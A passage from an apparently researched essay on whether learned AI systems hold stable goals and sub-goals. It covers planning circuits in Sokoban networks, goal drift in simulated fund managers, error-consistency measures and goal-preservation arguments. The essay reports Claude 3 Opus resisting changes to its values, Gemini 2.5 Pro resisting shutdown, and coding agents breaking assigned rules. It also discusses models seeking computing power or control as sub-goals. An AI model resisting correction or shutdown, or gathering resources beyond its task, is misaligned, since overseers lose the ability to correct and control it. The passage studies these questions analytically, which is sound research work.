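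Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The researchers targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each step on the way there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent better than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found. These averages describe single steps, so the agent was less likely to follow a whole path. An agent that took each correct step with a probability of 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time.

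Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context, much as shard theory would predict. It is less clear that their edits changed a goal. They also subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese made to the activations, which made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. But they note that this often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese. The edits may therefore have changed where the network registered cheese rather than which goal it pursued.

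### A plan for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in model of the game's rules or code for planning. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board and updating them three times per move.

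The researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for the square in question, so it had 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped. The numbers for each square therefore contain a forecast of what will happen there.

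When the researchers drew the forecasts as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two parts met. Some routes also changed as the network updated. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, where it would have kept the agent from reaching another box and target. A few updates later, the arrows showed a longer route for that box. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes switched to a free target.

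Extra time improved the agent's plan. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the forecasts became more and more accurate. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three extra moves when it was 14 squares long. This makes sense if the planned route has to extend backward from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push.

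To test whether the network used these forecasts, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally used the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level using the long route.

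| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe's weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits presumably worked sometimes because they disrupted the short route and left only the long one. Some sets of random weights also did much better than others, so the result for boxes in layer 1 is fairly weak, though the result for boxes in layer 3 is strong. After a successful edit, the arrows also showed the long route, which suggests that the edit had changed the plan as well as the next move.

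These levels were simple and made for the experiment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried similar edits on a network of the same design in ordinary hard levels. Their edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if they tried all the other directions and counted a success whenever at least one worked without trapping the box. For the agent's path, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. So this network's behavior depends most on its plans for the boxes, and the near-perfect results for the agent's path don't carry over to harder levels.

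### How the network builds its plan

In their later work, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the network's channels without using probes and found 59 that hold the plan directly. For instance, a channel may have high values on exactly those squares from which a box will move right. They then erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves, so that the network had to recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The larger number of plan channels does not fully explain this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

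Once they knew what the channels meant, the researchers could work out much of the planning method from the weights that connect them:

1. Weights that process the picture of the board switch on the first squares of a route next to each box and each target.
2. Other weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones start a turn, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.
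3. Walls produce negative values. The copying weights carry these back along the route, which erases a dead end and gives another route a chance to grow.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

To check the third step, the researchers searched 512 levels for places where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the fading in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and in 49% of cases in channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses. They found the same main structures in four more networks that had started training from different random weights.

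The network must also plan for two pushes across the same square at different times. It keeps the later push in a channel for distant moves, then transfers it to a channel for imminent moves after the first push. Like a goal stack, this mechanism stores moves for later, although no programmer designed it.

The plan differs from the reward in how it treats route length. In training, the agent received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it put on a target, −1 for each box it took off one, and −0.1 for every step. But the strength of a route in the plan channels doesn't fall with its length, as it would if the network scored routes by expected reward. A short route still usually becomes the plan, because all routes grow at about the same speed and a short one is the first to connect a box with a target.

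The researchers confirmed this by starting the network with two half-built routes for one box. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each lacked two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one. Training had penalised every step, and the network had become quick, but the values that decide between routes did not represent that penalty. The part of the network that predicts reward probably takes length into account by counting the squares in the plan.

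### The claim to have found a learned optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, with its own search and objective, and that it therefore shows such agents exist. They can point to a process that builds and prunes routes, and to route strengths that work like scores. They also note that these scores differ from the reward, as an internal objective might, but that the difference is harmless.

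The case for search is good, since the network represents competing routes at the same time and keeps one. The case for an objective is more debatable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense. The later paper finds the values in the plan itself, since the same number that marks a square as part of a route also measures how strongly the network favours that route. The definition allows this, but it makes it hard to tell whether the network compares routes by some criterion or one route simply displaces another. The half-built routes show this difficulty, because which route won depended on a head start.

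The edits in these studies changed how boxes got to targets, not whether the network sent them there. An edit that made the network competently push boxes onto something else in many levels would be much better evidence of an objective. The link between boxes and targets seems to be built into the weights that start and extend routes. If so, the network is a planner without a goal slot, even if it has an internal objective.

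### Whether "this box to that target" is a sub-goal

The natural candidate for a sub-goal in Sokoban is getting a particular box onto a particular target. Researchers have tested these networks for some, but not all, of the five features of a programmed sub-goal.

The right probes or channels reveal a box's route and the target it leads to. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to read the pairing of box and target directly, by identifying which box and which target would come next. These probes scored 74 and 54 on an accuracy measure that goes up to 100, but when the researchers used them to edit the network, its behaviour changed accordingly in only about 5% of cases. The routes control the network's behaviour, while the pairing can be read but has little effect, like the second number in the taxi's network.

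The link to a higher goal is the feature with the least evidence. Routes for different boxes affect each other. In one level, two boxes were heading for the same target. The box that could reach no other target kept it, and the other box got a new route. A planner that took the whole level into account would do the same. But nobody has found a part of the network that represents the goal "all boxes on targets" or connects each route to it. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

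Routes lapse when the agent has completed them, because each new picture of the board cancels the move just made. It is less clear whether they lapse when the goal they serve no longer needs them. A direct test would be to remove a box and a target halfway through a level and see whether the route between them disappears. One hint is that the 2024 paper mentions in passing that the agent goes round in circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable. That would fit with routes lapsing, but it doesn't show what happened to the plans for the remaining boxes. Another hint comes from Bush and colleagues, who showed their network boards with no agent on them, where no plan could be carried out. The network still formed routes. In some cases it later lost them, and the researchers could not explain why.

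The evidence on replacement is better. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, which had never happened in training. In all five levels they show, the network formed a new route to the same target. It probably had no stored response to this event, so the result counts against the view that it has only narrow habits. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five levels. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones. These levels were made by hand as illustrations, so they don't show how often replacement succeeds.

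Both groups tested predictable editing more thoroughly than any other feature, but they edited only the route. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. It also tended to resist edits that would have trapped a box. A program with a goal stack would behave like this if someone kept changing one of its sub-goals, left the goal above it alone, and then let it plan again.

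A box's route is therefore more plausibly a sub-goal than the pairing of box and target is. Researchers can read and edit the route, and the network can replace it, but its connection to a higher goal is still only inferred from behaviour.

The same network may have another sub-goal that nobody has located inside it. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does so to gain time for planning, and found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the agent stand still for six moves first, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared. Under the behavioural definition of intention, the circling should decrease in this way if it was a means of gaining time, because the agent had already been given that time. A learned rule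 such as "keep walking while the plan is changing" would produce the same result.

### Maps and plans in a language model

The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, and its channels are laid out like the board, which makes a plan comparatively easy to find. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, has about 15,000 times as many weights and no such layout. This is the model that sometimes fetched a useless key in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The researchers also recorded its activations while it found its way through grids one move at a time, both just before it began its written reasoning and just before it gave its answer.

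The researchers tried to reconstruct the grid cell by cell from the earlier activations. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39% of cells correctly, and a larger probe that could combine activations in more complicated ways identified 76%. The larger probe placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

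Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66% from those after it. Its best result for the first five moves together was 7%, from activations before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The activations thus contain weak information about a plan, which fades as the reasoning focuses on the next move. The largest of the probe sizes tested did not do consistently better, which makes it less likely that the probes were solving the grids themselves.

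The model might have made some of its mistakes because it was heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the researchers decoded. But a wrong move can easily fit an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. At every grid size, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map. The decoded map fitted the moves better only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, which also gives any move more ways to count as right.

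The researchers mostly failed to show that the model uses this information. They patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, but the model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching every layer at the text of the grid is much like showing the model another grid. Patching single layers at the kind of positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The researchers leave open whether the map in GPT-OSS-20B affects the model's moves, which was also unknown for the Sokoban plan before anyone edited it.

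### Planned rhymes

There is better causal evidence that language models prepare particular words in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active at the break between the two lines, before the model wrote the second. According to Anthropic, the researchers had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations rest on measured causal effects but hold only for the prompt in question. They contrast this with their own account of the Sokoban network, which comes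 from its weights and applies to any level.

Later work turned the finding into a test. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if some part of it represents a word it has not yet reached, and changing that part also changes what the model writes before that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a similar definition. Their example is a model that is about to call someone an accountant and so has to write "an" instead of "a". In models that plan, features that represent "accountant" cause the model to write "an", which makes writing "an" a very small sub-goal of writing "accountant".

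Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found that larger models planned better. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise separates representations that a probe can detect from those that patching shows the model uses, and counts only the latter as active planning. By that standard, the rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence of planning than the maps in GPT-OSS-20B, even though a map and a route look more like what people usually mean by a plan.

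A planned rhyme covers only one line of verse. The Claude models in the 2026 security incidents worked on one task for 10 hours or more, and none of these experiments on language models found a goal that lasts that long. Nor did any of them trace a sub-goal to the goal it serves, or redirect a model across many situations by editing one stored outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal at all.

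Written reasoning makes sub-goals harder to find, because a sub-goal may be partly in the text and partly in the activations. The grid with the key would be a manageable place to look for one. If researchers could remove the locked door from the model's internal map while leaving it in the prompt, a model that fetches the key to open the door should no longer fetch it.

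## Whether learned goals are stable

A plan for one line of verse only has to last a few moments, but people usually expect a goal to last longer. They may expect a system to keep the same goal throughout a long task, across different situations, or across different descriptions of the same situation. They may also expect the goal to last through further training, even if the system could change itself.

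To count as a goal, something must stay fairly stable over a task. If a taxi lost the school as its destination after two junctions, its later turns would serve no goal. Similarly, a sub-goal makes sense only if the goal above it is still there after the sub-goal is reached. Giving up a goal early for a good reason doesn't make the goal unstable. For example, Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent gives up once it no longer believes that success is possible.

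A goal needs only some stability across situations to count as a goal. It should survive a change of wording that makes no difference to the outcome, but a person who wants company on Friday and solitude on Saturday still has goals. A goal also doesn't need to survive further training. Someone who trained as a pianist and then took up law did want to be a pianist. Whether a goal will last still matters a great deal to anyone predicting what a system will do next year.

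### Goal drift in long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, the tendency of an AI agent to move away from its assigned goal over time. They put a language model in charge of a simulated investment fund and instructed it in its prompt either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals called for different stocks. In one version, the model also received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These favoured the other goal but did not include a direct instruction to switch.

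The drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of the budget that the model puts into the right stocks. If the share is 80% in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with it, the score is 0.2. After 30 simulated quarters, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one, nearly eliminated the drift.

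Some of this drift may have reflected a reasonable inference that the fund's aims had changed, rather than a loss of the goal. A human manager might infer the same after repeatedly hearing from stakeholders that emissions mattered. The stronger prompt ruled out that interpretation.

Another version of the experiment tested sub-goals more directly. The model's main goal was low emissions, but its instructions were to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. A programmed sub-goal should lapse at that point, and the model's instructions were to sell its high-emission stocks then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which took more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other three models drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially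 after only 16 quarters. All the models were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the first phase. When they replaced it with an equally long run of one repeated token, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the model's own past responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of such responses. They took this as evidence that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, as they acknowledge. A model that copied the random strings would also stop trading, and so get the worst possible score without adopting another goal.

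*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, and with a strong prompt, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its assigned goal. Several models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift. Models that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

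Models found it harder to switch to the main goal, profit, after a long period of pursuing the sub-goal, low emissions. Most recognised that they should now pursue profit and stopped applying the sub-goal to new investments, but they kept the low-emission stocks they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected its holdings within ten quarters.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can drift from its goal. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later context. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent loses the connection between the goal and the thing it is about. For example, an agent driving a taxi to take a child to school would lose the goal of the trip under commitment drift, but under binding drift it would keep the goal "school" and drive to the wrong one. The models that named the right goal but kept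 the wrong stocks had clearly not lost the goal. They may have failed to connect it with the stocks they already owned, or they may just have managed the sale badly.

Menon and colleagues also tried the equivalent of editing a line on a goal stack. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the original prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, although with reasoning it usually switched. The General Problem Solver would have acted on the new goal as soon as it read it, but for some of these models, the record of their past actions influenced their behavior more than the stated goal. Similarly, a reminder lost its effect on Claude Mythos 5 as the model's own activity accumulated.

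All these experiments test goals assigned in a prompt. They measure how reliably a model follows instructions, and following instructions is at most one of the goals it may have learned. Arike and colleagues say they did not test goals acquired in training.

### Consistent and random errors

A system that has learned the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, a stable wrong goal is a poor explanation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement by splitting a model's error into two parts:

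error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a taxi makes the same trip four times, and each time someone records how many blocks past the school it stops, using a negative number if it stops short.

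| Stops | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| −3, 3, −3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 75% |

The taxi in the top row behaves as if its destination were three blocks beyond the school. The taxi in the next row stops just as far from the school each time, but no single wrong destination explains where it stops.

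Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. To check that this was not only because hard questions take longer, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent.

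Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that such networks learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to carry out a long series of steps towards it.

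Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and o4-mini's answers to the science questions followed this rule. An agent acting in the world can seldom average over several attempts, because it can't undo what it has done and try again.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One objection is that the measure is a proportion, so a system that almost never errs can still score as highly incoherent. For example, the last taxi in the table stops at the school three times out of four and misses by one block the other time, yet its error-incoherence is 75%. A very capable system with a score like that could still pursue a goal effectively. RobertM also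 points out that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones, and that errors due to lack of ability are weak evidence of what a system is trying to do.

One of the researchers accepted part of this criticism, agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about long reasoning. A long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The scatter might then come from the questions, and would appear even among attempts at the same question.

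The measure compares separate attempts, so it cannot show whether a model is consistent within one attempt. Suppose a model picks a different goal each time it starts and then pursues it skilfully to the end. Its results will vary widely enough to count as incoherent, even though it had a clear goal in every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. This is good evidence that the model has no fixed attitude to disconnection, but each answer might still have guided what the model did next.

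### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Mazeika and others found more consistency in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function, one number for each outcome, that would reproduce the choices. If u_i and u_j are the numbers for outcomes i and j, the model should be more likely to choose i the larger u_i − u_j is. No set of numbers fits if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers found that utility functions could fit the models' choices, and fit them better as models became more capable. They concluded that models develop value systems of their own.

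Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the orderly choices but found that the preferences behind them had no effect on how hard a model worked. They fitted utilities to each of seven models' choices among countries, religions, animal species and policies, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave each model writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for.

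| What the researchers compared | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The top figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other three show that the models could write better or worse, and that the panel could detect the difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the harmful outcomes came with a similar story and did lower the quality of the work.

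On most accounts, a goal leads a system to take steps towards it. The model could have written a better essay to bring about an outcome it had repeatedly chosen, but it did not. These preferences are stable in that one ranking fits a model's answers to many questions of the same kind, but they don't carry over to a situation where the model could act on them. Under the behavioural view, this counts against calling them goals. Someone who holds the structural view could reply that the network represents the ranking but did not use it when planning in this task.

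Critics sometimes also cite inconsistency in models' estimates of other people's preferences, though this is only indirect evidence about whether models have coherent preferences of their own. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If the answers are 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, a payment of 10 dollars should make an exchange fair. The models' answers were too inconsistent in this way for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully.

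Developers want good behaviour to carry over between situations, but their results have been uneven. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on ethical advice had carried over much further than training on examples close to the test.

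### Whether a system would protect its goal

The blogger nostalgebraist asked in 2022 why anyone should expect a capable AI system to have a fixed final goal. Being capable means being good at reaching many kinds of sub-goal, which doesn't obviously require a single goal that directs all these abilities and that the system's own thinking can never revise. People are capable and don't seem to have such a goal, since they reconsider what they want as they learn.

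The classical answer is that once a system has a goal, it has a reason to keep it. Suppose a system wants paperclips and can make 10 a day. It may also change its own goal to making cakes. Today it will make 10 paperclips either way, but tomorrow it will make 10 cakes if it has changed its goal. Whether it prefers to keep the goal depends on how it evaluates the two days:

| What the system counts | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
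|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 |
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Each day's success at that day's goal | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a system that makes paperclips today could have its goal changed to making cakes tomorrow. It has a reason to protect its present goal only if it counts paperclips on both days. If it considers only today, it is indifferent to the change. If it measures success by whatever goal it has at the time, it would prefer to change if cakes were easier to make. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter proved a general version of this in 2016. In their model, an agent has no incentive to change its goal if it foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its present goal.

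The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object that abandoning a goal is not irrational, even for an agent that cares only about taking effective means to its ends. They call this the timing problem. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. She gives up the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She never fails at a goal she has, because nobody offers her cake on Monday, and she no longer has the goal when she declines the slice.

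A critic replied that Ronya could foresee this on Monday. She will refuse one slice of cake if she drops the goal and none if she keeps it, so by the goal she has on Monday, she should keep it. In the critic's view, the argument works only for an agent that ignores the future or doesn't judge the future by its present goal. Southan answered that Ronya can foresee Tuesday's refusal and still consider it irrelevant, because she will not have the goal when it happens. He added that he was arguing only that AI systems would make no mistake in reasoning if they changed their goals, not predicting that they will change them.

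The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of goal. Ronya's goal resembles an appetite, and if an appetite disappears there is nothing left to satisfy. But a person who wants to save a sister with pneumonia wants her to survive even if they later stop wanting to help. They would refuse a pill that removes the wish to help, because the sister might die. For goals about outcomes in the world, the critic's reply therefore seems right as a prediction of what a far-sighted planner would do, even if the philosophers are right that no rule of rationality forbids taking the pill.

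The prediction has exceptions. A system might change its goal if people would otherwise switch it off for having that goal, and if pursuing the new goal would still partly achieve the old one. The prediction also applies only to systems that plan far enough ahead, judge the future by their present goals and take into account that those goals can change. A network made up of habits does none of this, and a patchwork of context-dependent drives may do it for only some of its drives.

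Developers also update trained networks, and a network can try to protect its goals from an update only through its behavior during training. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being prompted to, so goal protection can occur in a learned system. But OpenAI's o3 became far more responsive to its grader's preferences during reinforcement learning, which shows how much a model's motives can change in training. A learned goal may also survive without being protected, because later training never selects against it.

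### Sub-goals without a lasting final goal

Final goals may vary from one session to the next, because a new prompt assigns a new task or because the model settles on a different goal each time, but sub-goals need not vary as much. The taxi gets a new destination from each passenger, but it needs to charge whenever the trip is long and the battery is low, so an observer could predict its charging stops without knowing the destinations. Similarly, if staying switched on or gaining control helps with most tasks, a model could arrive at those sub-goals in most sessions without having either as a lasting goal. The critic in the dispute about Gemini's shutdown tests relied on this point.

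The argument still needs the final goal to be somewhat stable. Within a session, that goal has to last until the sub-goal has helped achieve it, and the system has to work out each time that the sub-goal would help. The experiments with the investment fund suggest that recent models can often keep an assigned goal long enough. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models also kept working on security exercises for 10 hours or more, though partly through what looked like momentum.

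Recurring behaviour can also come from a learned habit, or from something the system values in every session. Researchers can test for these explanations by changing the assigned goal so that the behaviour no longer serves it, then checking whether the behaviour stops. Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown, for example, stopped once its task was finished.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) changed the assigned goal more thoroughly, by reversing it. They gave three coding models a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the model to keep users' records anonymous, and the opposite rule required it to pass on the full records because they were more useful. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule the model had been given.

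GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke a rule that opposed privacy when the comments defended privacy. They hardly ever broke a rule that favored privacy, even when the comments argued for usefulness. GPT-5 mini was similarly one-sided about security. It first followed a rule that put speed above security, but by the ninth task it broke that rule in every run. Unlike these two models, Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy under pressure.

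If the models had protected privacy only as a means to the assigned goal, reversing the goal should have reversed the behaviour. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 still favoured privacy under both rules, so this looks more like a lasting value or a trained habit of careful programming. The behaviour recurred across different assigned goals without being a sub-goal of them. The study covers only three pairs of values, all related to safety, and in none of them was the recurring behaviour an attempt to gain resources or control. A similar experiment with access to computing power, useful for one assigned goal and useless for another, would test the argument about recurring sub-goals directly.

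Even if the argument is right, a sub-goal that a model rediscovers in each session is less able to sustain a long project than a lasting one. Suppose that more computing power would help in 90% of sessions, and that the model works this out in 80% of those. It will then seek computing power in 72% of sessions, which may look like a permanent desire. But if the sessions are independent, the chance that it does so in ten sessions in a row is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, so a project that needed all ten would usually fail. A model that will have a different task tomorrow also has no reason to save resources for it today, unless its current goal extends beyond today.

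Agents that leave files and notes for later sessions are not independent in this way. In the investment experiment, some models picked up another model's drift just from reading the record of its trades. Similarly, a model might read that earlier sessions had been collecting computing power and keep collecting it, even though its own task didn't require any.
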